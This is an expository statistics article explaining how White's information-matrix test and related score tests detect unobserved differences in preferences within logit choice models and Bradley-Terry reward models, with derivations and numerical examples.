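# Information-matrix and score tests for hidden differences in preference in choice models

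## Choice models and what pooling different people does to them

A choice model is a statistical model that uses the features of a set of options to predict the probability that a person will pick each one. Economists fit such models to the choices of commuters, shoppers and car buyers, and AI developers fit a close relative to people's comparisons of two chatbot answers. The first model usually has one set of weights for everybody in the data. But people rarely all want the same things, and the fitted weights alone don't show how much disagreement they average over. Information-matrix tests and score tests are two related ways to look for that disagreement using only this single fit, before building a model of who differs and how.

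### Random utility, the logit and reward models

Most choice models start from random utility, an idea the psychologist L. L. Thurstone introduced in the 1920s. In Train's (2003) *Logit*, the utility of an option is the sum of a part V, which the researcher knows up to some parameters, and a part ε, which the researcher treats as random. The person chooses the option with the highest utility. Usually V is a weighted sum β′x, where x lists the option's features and β holds the taste coefficients, the weights a person gives to those features.

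The random part of a choice model can represent either variation within one person or differences between people. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that one person who draws a new utility function at every choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but differing utilities who each choose once. Economists liked this equivalence because it let them keep the assumption that each individual is consistent. But it also means that data with one choice per person cannot, on their own, show whether people differ.

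The logit model follows from a particular assumption about ε. If the random parts are independent across options and people and follow the type I extreme value distribution, whose distribution function Imbens and Wooldridge (2007) give as exp(−exp(−ε)), then

P(option j) = exp(V_j) / Σ_k exp(V_k).

With two options, the choice probabilities depend only on the difference in utility. Course slides from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, derive the logistic distribution of the difference between two extreme value errors, which makes the probability of choosing option 1 over option 2 equal to σ(V₁ − V₂), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). When V₁ and V₂ are rewards or scores of items that people compare in pairs, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

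The EPFL formula also multiplies the utility difference by a factor μ, which sets the noise scale, or how random a person's choices are. Analysts can estimate only the product of μ and β from choices, so they fix μ at 1. Two people with the same preferences will therefore have different coefficients if one chooses more carelessly.

Reward models use the same formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two responses to a prompt and mark the better one, and developers train a reward model to give each response a number r that accounts for those marks. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the objective as the average of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which training maximises. To see that this is a logit likelihood, list the two responses in any fixed order, let z be the first reward minus the second, and let y be 1 if the first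 response won and 0 otherwise. A win for the first contributes log σ(z). A win for the second contributes log σ(−z), which equals log(1 − σ(z)). The total is

Σ [ y log σ(z) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(z)) ],

the log-likelihood of a binary logit. If the reward is a weighted sum of features that a language model computes, then z is the weights times the difference in features, and training is ordinary logistic regression on those differences. The number of weights is large: Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. Developers normally train the whole network and not only the last layer of weights, so the equivalence with a linear logit is exact only when the features stay fixed. In either case a constant added to every reward cancels out, and comparisons can pin down only differences in reward.

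### Score, Hessian and three ways to test

Let d be the difference in features in one comparison and p = σ(β′d) the fitted probability that the first option wins. Maximum likelihood picks the β under which the observed choices are most probable. Two derivatives of the log-likelihood matter for everything that follows. The first, the score, is

s(β) = Σ (y − p) d,

a sum of residuals (observed choice minus fitted probability), each multiplied by its feature difference. At the maximum likelihood estimate the score is zero. The matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, is

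H(β) = −Σ p(1 − p) d d′.

The choices y do not appear in the Hessian of the logit log-likelihood. McFadden notes this for the logit in general, and also notes that the log-likelihood is strictly concave, so it has a single peak and fitting is easy. The information matrix is the expected Hessian with its sign reversed, and it measures how sharply the log-likelihood falls away from the peak. In a correct model, it also equals the expected outer product of the score. White's information-matrix test checks whether that equality holds in the data.

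A test starts from a null hypothesis, which here is that everyone has the same β. Engle (1984), in *Wald, Likelihood Ratio, and Lagrange Multiplier Tests in Econometrics*, defines the size of a test as the probability of rejecting a true null, and its power as the probability of rejecting a false one. Engle prefers "fail to reject" to "accept" because a test with little power will often not reject a false null, as the data may contain little information about it.

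Three classical tests compare a restricted model with a more general one. Engle explains them by picturing the log-likelihood as a hill, with the unrestricted estimate at the top and the null value on the slope. The Wald test uses the horizontal distance between the two points, the likelihood-ratio test uses the difference in height, and the score test uses the steepness at the null value, which should be nearly zero if the null is true. Arellano (2002), in *Lagrange Multiplier Test*, gives the score statistic as q′I⁻¹q, where q is the score of the general model and I is the information matrix, both evaluated at the restricted estimate. In large samples it follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are restrictions. C. R. Rao proposed the score form in 1948 and S. D. Silvey introduced the name "Lagrange multiplier test" in 1959, so the literature uses both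 names.

The three are usually close, as a small example shows. Suppose two responses are compared 100 times, the first wins 60, and the null hypothesis is that they are equally good. The 5% critical value is 3.84.

| Test | Models to estimate | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | unrestricted only | distance between estimates | 4.17 |
| Likelihood ratio | both | drop in log-likelihood | 4.03 |
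| Score | restricted only | slope at the restricted estimate | 4.00 |

Engle proves that the three statistics have the same limiting distribution when the null is true or nearly true. They can differ far from the null or in small samples. The second column shows the practical difference between them.

### What one coefficient does to two kinds of people

Neglected heterogeneity is variation across people in coefficients that the fitted model treats as the same for everyone. Its effect on a logit is easy to compute in an example where annotators compare answers that differ only in length. Half of the annotators do not care about length (coefficient 0) and half prefer longer answers (coefficient 2), so the mean coefficient is 1.

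| Gap in length | Indifferent half picks longer | Other half picks longer | Everyone together | Logit with the mean coefficient | Coefficient that would match everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 61.6% | 62.2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 88.1% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 50.0% | 98.2% | 74.1% | 88.1% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 50.0% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 98.2% | 0.27 |

The pooled curve levels off at 75%, because half the annotators choose either option with equal probability however large the gap. A logistic curve with a positive coefficient rises towards 100%, so no single coefficient fits all four rows. If every comparison had the same gap, one coefficient would match the pooled share perfectly, and nobody could detect the two groups from single choices. The evidence of a mixture comes from how the fit changes from one gap to another.

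The pooled estimate also depends on which comparisons the annotators are given. In a very large sample, maximum likelihood gives 0.59 when the comparisons are split evenly between gaps of 1 and 2, but 0.33 when they are split evenly between gaps of 2 and 4, even though the annotators' preferences are the same. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows the same dependence in direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In its example of two annotator types and three responses, raising the sampling share of the third response from 2% to 4% reverses the learned ranking of the other two.

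A more flexible reward function would not fix the fit, because under Bradley–Terry the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), add up along a chain of comparisons. Take three answers of length 0, 1 and 2. The pooled log-odds are 0.80 for each step of one unit, so they should be 1.60 for the two-unit comparison, but they are 1.05. Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models need not be a Bradley–Terry model, using a cycle of comparisons. Under Bradley–Terry, the probability that A beats B, times the probability that B beats C, times the probability that C beats A, equals the same product taken in the other direction. In their example, two equally common types have rewards of (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4) for the three responses, and the pooled products are 0.0478 and 0.0491. Detecting a difference this small would take a great many comparisons.

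McFadden's survey contains a formula that shows where the bending comes from. He takes normal errors with variance s₀² and independent normal taste coefficients with means β_k and variances s_k². The probability of choosing the first of two options is then

Φ( β′d / √(2s₀² + Σ_k s_k² d_k²) ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Disagreement about a feature acts as extra noise, and the variance of that noise grows with the square of the gap in the feature. A single logit has noise of one fixed size, so it can only compensate by shrinking its coefficients.

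Pooling different people usually shrinks the estimated coefficients, as several literatures have found. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on models of social networks, explains that leaving out a predictor adds unexplained variation, and because the noise scale is fixed, the remaining coefficients shrink. This can happen even when people differ only in their starting points and all respond alike. *Randomization Does Not Justify Logistic Regression* (2008) proves that if a treatment multiplies each person's odds of success by the same factor above 1, and people start from different odds, the factor computed from pooled success rates is strictly closer to 1. For example, if one person starts with a 10% chance of success, another starts with 90%, and the true factor is 4, the pooled factor is 1.78.

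The direction of the error in a pooled coefficient is predictable only when the hidden differences are unrelated to the features. *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026) explains that when the two are correlated, the pooled coefficient reflects both shrinkage and confounding, so the total error can be positive or negative.

The size of the distortion varies a lot in practice. In soft-drink demand estimates in *Penalized GMM Framework for Inference on Functionals of Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Estimators* (2026), the price coefficient goes from −13.5 in a plain logit to −44.1 when tastes for sugar and caffeine can vary. But the two specifications also use different instruments (the outside variables that isolate the effect of price), the price coefficient is only borderline significant, and the paper treats the plain logit as the more reliable benchmark.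 The distortion was small in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, where McFadden and Train (2000) simulated a population in which half the people had coefficients (2, 0) and half had (0, 2), and the pooled estimates stayed close to the average. Each feature in that experiment was plus or minus one half for two of the three options and zero for the third, so no two options differed by more than 1 on either feature. The logistic curve is nearly straight over small gaps, and averaging straight lines gives a line with the mean slope, which is why the first row of the table above is so close to the mean coefficient. The pooled coefficient can therefore be near the mean coefficient, though in general the two differ, and a mean that is roughly right can still hide two groups with opposite preferences.

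### Why not fit the mixture straight away

The obvious remedy is a model that lets people differ. A mixed logit is a logit whose taste coefficients come from a distribution G across people, with choice probability

P(j) = ∫ L(j; β) dG(β),

where L(j; β) is the logit probability of option j for a person with coefficients β. If G has finitely many types, the model is a latent-class model. McFadden and Train prove that mixed logits can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes, under mild conditions. They are frank that the theorem gives no practical guidance on which family of distributions to choose or how many terms to include.

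The analyst must make that choice and also compute the integral, which in general has no closed form. *Closed-Form Bayesian Inferences for the Logit Model via Polynomial Expansions* describes the same problem in Bayesian inference and avoids it only by approximating the likelihood. Analysts usually simulate the integral instead. They draw many coefficient vectors from G, compute the logit probability for each, and average the probabilities, repeating this at every step of the search for the best parameters. The simulation noise affects the results. McFadden and Train found that, with 250 draws per observation, a standard formula understated the standard errors by 10 to 20%.

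Comparing a fitted mixture with the single logit is also awkward. Engle discusses hypotheses under which some parameters are not identified. A two-type mixture is an example, because if both types have the same coefficients, any share of each type fits the data equally well. The likelihood-ratio statistic then does not have its standard distribution, so the analyst has no ready critical value.

A score test avoids most of this work because it needs only the restricted model, which here is the plain logit, whose likelihood has a single peak. McFadden and Train give that as their reason for wanting a test "based solely on MNL model estimates" (MNL is the multinomial logit), and they show that the large-sample distribution of their version under the null does not depend on how the mixture is parameterised. However, the test does not use the shape of the mixture even when the analyst has a good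 idea of it. Engle observes the same trade-off in a score test for unequal error variances, where the statistic does not depend on the assumed form of the variance function. A single test is then optimal against small departures from the null, whatever their form, but a Wald or likelihood-ratio test built on the correct form might do better against large departures.

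## White's test and Chesher's proof that it detects varying parameters

The information-matrix equality follows from the fact that probabilities add up to one. Write f(y; β) for the probability that a model with parameters β gives to an outcome y, or for the density if y is continuous. Whatever the value of β,

Σ_y f(y; β) = 1,

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous outcomes. Hahn, Newey and Smith (2011), in *Tests for Neglected Heterogeneity in Moment Condition Models*, obtain the equality by differentiating this identity twice. The right-hand side is a constant, so every derivative of the left-hand side is zero. Let ∇f be the vector of first derivatives with respect to β and ∇²f the matrix of second derivatives. Differentiating once gives Σ ∇f = 0. Dividing and multiplying each term by f turns the sum into an expectation,

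E[∇f / f] = E[∇ log f] = 0,

so the score of a correct model is zero on average. Differentiating again and using the same trick gives

E[∇²f / f] = 0.

By the quotient rule, the matrix inside this expectation splits into two familiar parts:

∇²f / f = ∇² log f + (∇ log f)(∇ log f)′.

Under the information-matrix equality, the Hessian of one observation's log-likelihood and the outer product of its score sum to zero in expectation.

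The derivation uses f in two roles, as the function to differentiate and as the set of probabilities with which the outcomes occur. If the outcomes really occur with other probabilities g, the expectation becomes Σ g ∇²f / f, and nothing forces that to be zero. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, turned this into a test. Compute the matrix M = ∇²f / f for each observation at the fitted parameters, average it over the sample, and see whether the average is further from zero than chance would explain. With p parameters the matrix has p(p + 1)/2 distinct entries, so 3 for two parameters and 55 for ten. The analyst may use all of them or only some. If D holds the averages of the q chosen entries and V estimates the variance matrix of √n D, the statistic is

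n D′ V⁻¹ D,

which in large samples follows a chi-square distribution with q degrees of freedom if the model is correct. (V has to allow for the fact that β is itself an estimate, and how it does so strongly affects the rate of false alarms, a problem for a later section.)

White presented the test as a general check for misspecification, and some researchers still use it that way. Golden and Hosseinpourkhoshkbari (2026), in *Detection of Cognitive Diagnostic Model Misspecification using New Lancaster-Chesher Information Matrix Tests*, apply it to models of what students have mastered. They describe it as a comparison of two estimates of the covariance matrix of the estimated parameters, one computed from first derivatives and the other from second derivatives, which agree when the model is correct.

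A model of counts shows what an entry of M measures. Suppose an analyst records how many bus trips each of 100 people makes in a week, and fits a Poisson distribution with a single rate λ. Then M works out to [(y − λ)² − y]/λ². The fitted rate is the sample mean, so the average of M is

(sample variance − sample mean) / (sample mean)².

A Poisson variable has a variance equal to its mean, and the test checks that equality. If half of the people have a rate of 3 trips and the other half a rate of 5, the mean is 4 but the variance is 5. The extra 1 is the variance of the rates across people, so in this example a general check on the model detects that people differ.

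### A parameter with a small random part

Chesher (1984), in *Testing for Neglected Heterogeneity*, proved that White's test is a score test of the hypothesis that parameters have zero variance across individuals. This explains why the test gave the result it did in the bus-trip example.

The argument, in the form that Hahn and colleagues give it with slight changes of notation, begins by letting each person have parameters

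β_i = β + τ w_i,

where β is the mean, w_i is a random vector with mean zero and variance matrix Ω, and τ ≥ 0 sets how far people spread out. If τ = 0, everyone is the same. The analyst sees a person's outcome but not w_i, so the likelihood of that outcome is an average over the possible values of w:

g(y; τ) = E_w[ f(y; β + τw) ].

For small τ, expand f around β:

f(y; β + τw) = f + τ w′∇f + ½ τ² w′(∇²f)w + terms in τ³ and beyond.

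Then take the average over w. The term in τ disappears, because w has mean zero. The average of w′(∇²f)w is the trace of ∇²f times Ω, where the trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. After taking logarithms,

log g = log f + ½ τ² tr[ (∇²f / f) Ω ] + smaller terms.

A score test uses the slope of this expression at the null value. Here the slope with respect to τ at τ = 0 is zero for every possible outcome y, so it can't show whether the people in the sample differ. In Engle's picture of the log-likelihood as a hill, the ground at the null value is always level in the direction of τ.

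Chesher's way out was to measure the spread by its variance, η = τ². The expansion is then linear in η, and the slope at η = 0 is

½ tr[ (∇²f / f) Ω ].

(Differentiating g directly with respect to η gives 0/0 at this point, and L'Hôpital's rule leads to the same answer.) The matrix ∇²f / f is White's M. Written out entry by entry, the slope is

½ Σ_j Ω_jj M_jj + Σ_{j<k} Ω_jk M_jk.

So the variance of each coefficient multiplies its own diagonal entry of M, and each covariance multiplies the matching off-diagonal entry. An analyst who doesn't know Ω has to test all the entries together, which is the information-matrix test.

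Second derivatives come in because averaging a function over nearby points raises its value where it curves upwards and lowers it where it curves downwards. A normal density, seen as a function of its mean, curves upwards when the outcome lies more than one standard deviation from the mean, and downwards when it lies closer. Spreading the parameter out therefore makes outcomes far from the mean more probable and those close to it less so. In a correct model with one β for everybody, the two kinds of outcome balance and the average of M is close to zero, whereas an excess of distant outcomes makes the average positive.

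### What drops out of the test, and what stays in

Only the mean and variance of w appear in the slope. Its skewness enters with τ³ and its fourth moment with τ⁴, and both are negligible when τ is small. Two equal camps, a bell-shaped spread of tastes and a small minority with strong views therefore all give the same leading term if their variances are equal. Chesher highlights this insensitivity to the distribution in the abstract. It means the analyst doesn't have to choose a distribution for tastes, the choice that makes a mixed logit awkward. The count model shows the same insensitivity. Gu (2014), in *Neyman's C(α) Test for Unobserved Heterogeneity*, points out that L.-F. Lee derived a test for Poisson regression in 1986 by assuming that rates follow a gamma distribution, and that Lee noted that other distributions lead to the same statistic.

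Gu observes that because the test has power against so many alternatives, a rejection does not indicate which of them is plausible.

The best test depends on how the spread varies with the features. Gu compares two versions of the Poisson regression, one in which the spread of a person's rate is proportional to the rate's expected value and one in which it is proportional to the square root of that value. In simulations with 500 observations and 10,000 repetitions, the test designed for each case did better there than the other test. The information-matrix test, restricted to its entry for the intercept, uses the same function of the data as the test for the proportional case. In the square-root case, its power still rose towards 100% as the spread grew, but much more slowly than that of the test designed for that case. So in a model with covariates, White's test is the best available only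 against one pattern of variation, roughly the one in which the coefficients have the same variance whatever the features are.

The derivation also assumes that the random part w is unrelated to the features. If people who like long answers also tend to see pairs with larger gaps in length, then w does not average to zero at a given gap, and the term in τ remains. Hahn and colleagues consider this condition fairly innocuous. It holds by design in a survey that assigns questions at random, but it is less likely to hold where people choose what they respond to.

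### The linear regression case

For a linear regression the test turns into one that economists already used. Let y = x′β + u, where u is normal with variance s². Then

∇²f / f = (u²/s² − 1) x x′ / s².

Averaged over the sample, this measures whether squared residuals are larger where the squares and cross-products of the regressors are larger. White had published a test for this in 1980 as a test for heteroskedasticity, meaning that the variance of the errors differs across observations. *Information Matrix Test, Parameter Heterogeneity and ARCH* (Bera and Lee, 1989) describes running the test by regressing the squared residuals on the squares and cross-products of the regressors.

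Chesher's interpretation explains why varying slopes show up as unequal variances. If person i has slope β + τw_i, then

y = x′β + (τ x′w_i + u),

and the part in brackets has variance s² + τ² x′Ωx. Suppose half of the people have a slope of 0, half have a slope of 2, and the noise has variance 1. The pooled regression has a slope of 1, and the variance around the line is 1 at x = 0, 2 at x = 1 and 5 at x = 2. McFadden's formula for choices has the same structure. In a regression the analyst can see the growing scatter directly. A single choice shows only which option won, so the evidence has to come through the choice shares.

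In the regression, the test can't detect differences in people's intercepts. These differences add to the noise and can't be separated from it with one observation per person. Since x is always 1 for the intercept, the corresponding entry of M is the average of û²/ŝ² − 1, where û is the residual and ŝ² the fitted variance. That average is zero in every sample because ŝ² is the mean of the squared residuals. Gu states the general condition for detection, which is that the second derivative must not be a linear combination of the ordinary scores, since fitting the model has already set those to zero. The earlier example of annotators and answer length fails this condition when all comparisons have the same gap.

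The noise variance s² is also a parameter, so it adds entries to the matrix. Bera and Lee report Alastair Hall's 1987 result that, in large samples, the full test for a linear regression splits into a sum of three parts. These are the heteroskedasticity test, a test of the errors' skewness (whether they are lopsided) and a test of their kurtosis (whether their tails are heavier or lighter than the normal distribution's). An analyst who only wants to know whether slopes vary should leave out the extra entries, because errors that are not normal can make the full test reject even when all slopes are equal.

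Bera and Lee extended the interpretation to regressions in which each period's error depends on earlier errors. If the coefficient that links them varies at random, the variance of today's error depends on how large yesterday's was. The corresponding part of the information-matrix test includes, as a special case, Engle's 1982 score test for volatility that comes in bursts, which Engle had not set up as a test for a varying coefficient.

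### The zero score before and after 1984

The idea of using second derivatives to look for hidden variation predates Chesher. Gu traces it to Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott, who tested whether a Poisson rate varies in a somewhat neglected example from 1966. P. A. P. Moran worked out the large-sample behaviour of such tests in 1973. In 1983 D. R. Cox, studying overdispersion (more variation than a model allows), obtained results similar to Chesher's for a more general kind of mixture. Cox considered variances that shrink in proportion to 1/√n, which put the overdispersion at the limit of what a sample of size n can reveal. His statistic sums the same function of the data as White's, and Bera and Lee call it essentially the information-matrix test. Chesher added the connection to White's test, showing that this general check on a model works well against a specific alternative, varying parameters.

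The vanishing slope also occurs in other models. Lee and Chesher (1986), in *Specification testing when score test statistics are identically zero*, treated the problem in general. Their examples, according to Amengual, Bei and Sentana (2025), in *Hypothesis tests with a repeatedly singular information matrix*, include regressions on self-selected samples, models of how far firms fall short of efficient production, and certain mixtures. Lee and Chesher proposed what they called an extremum test. When the slope of the log-likelihood is always zero at the null value, the test uses the curvature there, which shows whether the null value is a local maximum that fits the data better than nearby values or a local minimum that fits worse. They proved that in large samples this test is equivalent to the likelihood-ratio test, both under the null and close to it. Often it is also the ordinary score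 test after a change of parameter, such as from a standard deviation to a variance.

When the slope is zero for several parameters at once, a change of parameter generally stops working. Amengual and colleagues show that transforming each parameter separately does not usually reproduce the likelihood-ratio test, and that different transformations typically give different statistics. They instead search over the directions in which the parameters could depart from the null. The resulting test matches the likelihood-ratio test in large samples and requires estimating only the restricted model.

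### Variances cannot be negative

Gu's paper treats these tests as C(α) tests, a framework that Neyman introduced in 1959. A C(α) test is a score test for models with other unknown parameters, here the mean coefficients β. It subtracts from the score for the tested parameter the part that is predictable from the scores for the other parameters. The analyst can then use any estimate of β whose error shrinks like 1/√n. With the maximum likelihood estimate from the restricted model, the C(α) test is the ordinary score test. Gu keeps the standard deviation τ as the parameter and uses the second derivative with respect to τ in place of the score.

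That choice removes an assumption about w. Chesher assumed its distribution was symmetric, and Moran needed its third moment to be zero, a condition he found hard to justify. Gu shows that the condition comes from using the variance, η, as the parameter. In terms of η, the expansion of the likelihood contains the third moment of w times η^(3/2). The second derivative of η^(3/2) grows without limit as η approaches zero, so the usual large-sample argument fails unless the third moment is zero. In terms of τ, η^(3/2) is just τ³. At the values of τ that matter, around n^(−1/4), τ³ is about n^(−3/4), and it multiplies a sum of mean-zero terms that grows only like n^(1/2). The product goes to zero, so skewness doesn't affect the large-sample argument. The statistic is unchanged, but the proof now covers skewed populations, such as one in which a third of the people disagree with the rest.

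Gu's framework also changes the decision rule. A variance can only be zero or positive, so only a positive slope is evidence that people differ. The chi-square version of White's test squares the deviation and treats both signs alike. In the bus-trip example, Gu's statistic reduces to

Z = √(n/2) × (sample variance / sample mean − 1),

which is 1.77 for 100 people with a mean of 4 and a variance of 5. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects when Z exceeds 1.645, so it rejects here. The two-sided test compares Z² = 3.13 with 3.84 and does not.

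Under the null, Z is negative half the time, and the one-sided test counts negative values as zero. The squared statistic therefore follows a mixture distribution that is zero with probability one half and otherwise chi-square with one degree of freedom. For two coefficients, the mixture depends on whether the test allows them to be correlated across people. If it does, it includes a covariance term, which can be positive or negative. The 5% critical values below assume that the components of the statistic are uncorrelated.

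| What may vary | Ordinary chi-square | Mixture of chi-squares |
|---|---|---|
| One coefficient | 3.84 | 2.71 |
| Two coefficients, independent of each other | 5.99 | 4.23 |
| Two coefficients, possibly correlated | 7.81 | 6.25 |

For one coefficient, Gu proves that the one-sided test is the most powerful against small departures. With several coefficients, no single test is best against every combination of variances, so Gu builds one from the likelihood-ratio test for the limiting problem. This test leaves some information unused because it does not impose the constraint that a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations.

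The C(α) test was moderately more powerful than the information-matrix test in Gu's simulations. Gu simulated regressions with repeated observations on each person and two slopes that varied around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.15. With 100 people and 50 observations each, the information-matrix test detected the variation in 48% of samples and the C(α) test in 57%, the largest gap in sixteen set-ups. Both tests rejected a true null in slightly under 5% of samples in this set-up, so the gap is not due to the C(α) test producing more false positives. With 200 people and 100 observations each, both tests detected the variation almost every time.

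A clearly negative value is evidence that the bus trips vary less than a Poisson distribution allows. Any mixture of Poisson distributions has a variance at least as large as its mean, so the model would then be wrong for some reason other than a mixture of rates. The one-sided test would not reject in that case, but the two-sided test would, and an inattentive analyst might report that people differ.

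### Sixteen times the data

Small hidden differences are hard to detect. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the variance τ² behaves like an ordinary score, so the smallest variance detectable with n observations shrinks like 1/√n. The smallest detectable standard deviation is the square root of that variance, so it shrinks only like n^(−1/4). Halving it therefore takes 2⁴ = 16 times as much data.

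In the bus-trip example, the typical value of Z is about √(n/2) × τ²/4, where τ is now the standard deviation of the rates in trips. Reaching 1.77 takes 100 people with τ = 1, 1,600 with τ = 0.5, and 25,600 with τ = 0.25. If the analyst knew who belonged to the low-rate half, the test would compare two means, and halving the difference would take only four times the data, rather than 16 times. A recorded characteristic that is closely related to the disagreement can therefore help more than many extra observations.

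These results describe small departures from the null. Gu acknowledges that little is known about the power of the C(α) test in finite samples or against large, fixed differences. The main competitor in those cases is the likelihood-ratio test. *Testing for Homogeneity in Mixture Models* (Gu, Koenker and Volgushev, 2013) revived it by fitting a mixture of unrestricted shape. Convex optimisation fits the mixture in less than a second for 200 observations and 300 possible parameter values, but the critical values still take work to obtain because they depend on the range of parameter values the analyst allows. When the data are normal with variance 1 and only the mean may vary, the simulated 5% critical value is 3.95 if the analyst allows means between −1 and 1, and 8.32 if the range is −4 to 4. Gu and colleagues recommend the likelihood-ratio test as a complement to C(α), which needs no such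 range and no mixture estimate.

### Other errors break the equality too

Chesher proved that varying parameters break the information-matrix equality, but other faults can break it too. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) lists omitted variables, nonlinearity and a wrong link function (the curve that turns utility into probability) alongside heterogeneity among the faults that the test can detect. In *The Panel Information Matrix Test*, Schumann (2026) wants to check a model's functional form and objects that the test often rejects because of neglected heterogeneity. A researcher looking for heterogeneity has the reverse problem, since the test may reject because the functional form is wrong.

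In a linear regression with one observation per person, it can be impossible for any test to distinguish varying slopes from noise whose variance changes with x, however large the sample. Suppose slopes are normal with variance τ² and the noise is normal with variance s². An outcome at x is then normal with variance s² + τ²x². The outcome has exactly the same distribution if everyone has the same slope and the noise is normal with variance s² + τ²x². McFadden made the corresponding point about data with one choice per person.

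In choice data, too, other problems can look like differences in preference. Suppose all annotators have the same preferences but one comparison in ten gets a random click. The share choosing the longer answer then levels off at 95% instead of approaching 100%, so large gaps in length produce more surprising choices than a single logit predicts. The two groups of annotators produced the same kind of excess. A logit that is linear in length will also fit poorly if everyone values extra length less and less as answers grow, even though the annotators don't disagree.

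What the test misses depends on the model. Bera and Lee stress that in a linear regression it compares second and higher moments and can't check the mean, so it doesn't detect errors that are correlated over time. In a binary choice model the mean and the variance are tied together, since a choice with probability p has variance p(1 − p). Mistakes in the predicted probability can therefore make the equality fail in a logit, even when the corresponding mistakes in a regression would go undetected. This makes the objection more serious for reward models, because an analyst can seldom be confident that the features and the curve are right.

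A rejection is first of all evidence against the whole fitted model, including its utility function, its link and the assumption that everyone has the same coefficients. Whatever its cause, it casts doubt on the usual standard errors, which rely on the information-matrix equality. White showed that the standard Wald, likelihood-ratio and score tests are invalid in a misspecified model, and gave more general statistics to use in their place. A rejection is also a good reason to fit a model with varying coefficients. The largest diagonal entries suggest where to start, since each one measures how fast the likelihood would rise if that coefficient began to vary. But the analyst should also fit alternatives with squared terms, interactions or a random-click rate, and check whether the test still rejects. The test alone is enough to conclude that people want different things only if the rest of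 the model is already known to be correct.

Repeated observations on the same people can relax that requirement, because lasting differences between individuals, unlike momentary fluctuations, show up in all of a person's choices. Schumann therefore gives each individual a separate intercept, called a fixed effect, and applies the information-matrix test to what remains, so that lasting differences in intercepts can no longer cause a rejection. But the fixed effect is a single number per person, so it doesn't absorb differences in how people weigh the features. A rejection can still come from those differences or from a wrong functional form.

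## Pairwise comparisons, with one or many choices per person

In a pairwise comparison, White's test amounts to counting upsets, which are wins for the option that the fitted model rates lower. With feature difference d, fitted probability p and choice y, one comparison has score (y − p)d and Hessian −p(1 − p)dd′. The matrix M is the outer product of the score plus the Hessian:

M = [(y − p)² − p(1 − p)] dd′.

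Since y can only be 0 or 1, y² equals y, and this simplifies to

M = (y − p)(1 − 2p) dd′.

If the model gives the first option in a pair a 90% chance of winning and that option loses, the factor in front of dd′ is (−0.9)(−0.8) = 0.72. If it wins, the factor is (0.1)(−0.8) = −0.08. The average factor is zero if the option loses one time in ten and positive if it loses more often. A pair that the model rates as even contributes nothing, because 1 − 2p is zero. The order of the two options doesn't matter, because swapping them changes the sign of both numbers in the product.

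Differences between people produce more upsets on lopsided pairs than the mean coefficient predicts, because the logistic curve flattens out near 0 and 1. If the mean coefficient implies a 90% share, people with a stronger taste than average can raise it by at most ten points, but people with a weaker or opposite taste can lower it by much more. The pooled share is therefore closer to one half.

### One choice per person

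Amengual, Fiorentini and Sentana, in *Information matrix tests for multinomial logit models*, derive the moment for any number of options, with the binary case above as the simplest. They also work out its variance when the model is correct. For two options the variance of the factor in front of dd′ is p − 5p² + 8p³ − 4p⁴, which factorises into p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)². Its covariance with the residual is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). An analyst needs both, because β is an estimate and part of any misfit disappears when the model is fitted. For a single coefficient the test statistic is

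Z = Σ (y − p)(1 − 2p)d² / √( Σ p(1 − p)[(1 − 2p)d² − cd]² ),

where c is the slope from regressing (1 − 2p)d² on d with weights p(1 − p). Subtracting cd removes the part that a change in β can absorb. Since the moment is a residual times a known quantity, an analyst can also run the test by adding that quantity to the logit as an artificial variable.

Suppose half of the annotators have a coefficient of 2 on answer length and the other half have a coefficient of 0. The gap in length is 1 in half of the comparisons and 3 in the other half, and each annotator makes one choice. In a very large sample, the pooled coefficient is 0.418.

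| Gap | Share picking the longer answer | Fitted p | Residual | (1 − 2p)d² | Mean moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 60.3% | +0.087 | −0.21 | −0.018 |
| 3 | 74.9% | 77.8% | −0.029 | −5.00 | +0.146 |

The fitted coefficient is too low for the small gap and too high for the large one. Nearly all the signal comes from the large gap, where the residual is smaller but the weight is 24 times as large. The mean moment over both rows is +0.064.

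After the correction for estimating β, the moment has a standard deviation of about 0.47 per comparison, so the expected value of Z is about 0.136√n. A two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power when that value reaches 2.80, which takes about 425 comparisons. A one-sided test, which rejects only for an excess of upsets, needs about 335. Detecting the same two groups takes about 1,200 comparisons if the gaps are 1 and 2, but only about 190 if they are 1 and 6. An analyst who can choose the comparisons should therefore include some with very wide gaps.

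With only two gaps and one coefficient, one degree of freedom is left to test, and White's statistic equals Pearson's chi-square for goodness of fit. The statistician Gordon Smyth showed that Pearson's statistic is itself a score test of the fitted model against the saturated model, which has a free probability for every distinct comparison. In this example, White's test therefore measures only how far two shares are from a logistic curve through 50%, and it gives no information about heterogeneity except its sign.

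Any other cause that bends the curve in the same way gives the same result. The shares would again be 69.0% and 74.9% if everyone had the same preferences but treated a gap of 3 as only 1.36 times as important as a gap of 1, or if everyone had coefficient 2 but clicked at random half of the time. A wrong link function can also matter, though the usual alternative to the logistic makes little difference over these gaps. If everyone chose with probability Φ(0.25d), with normal errors in place of extreme value errors, the mean moment would be about −0.001, a slight shortage of upsets, because the normal distribution has thinner tails.

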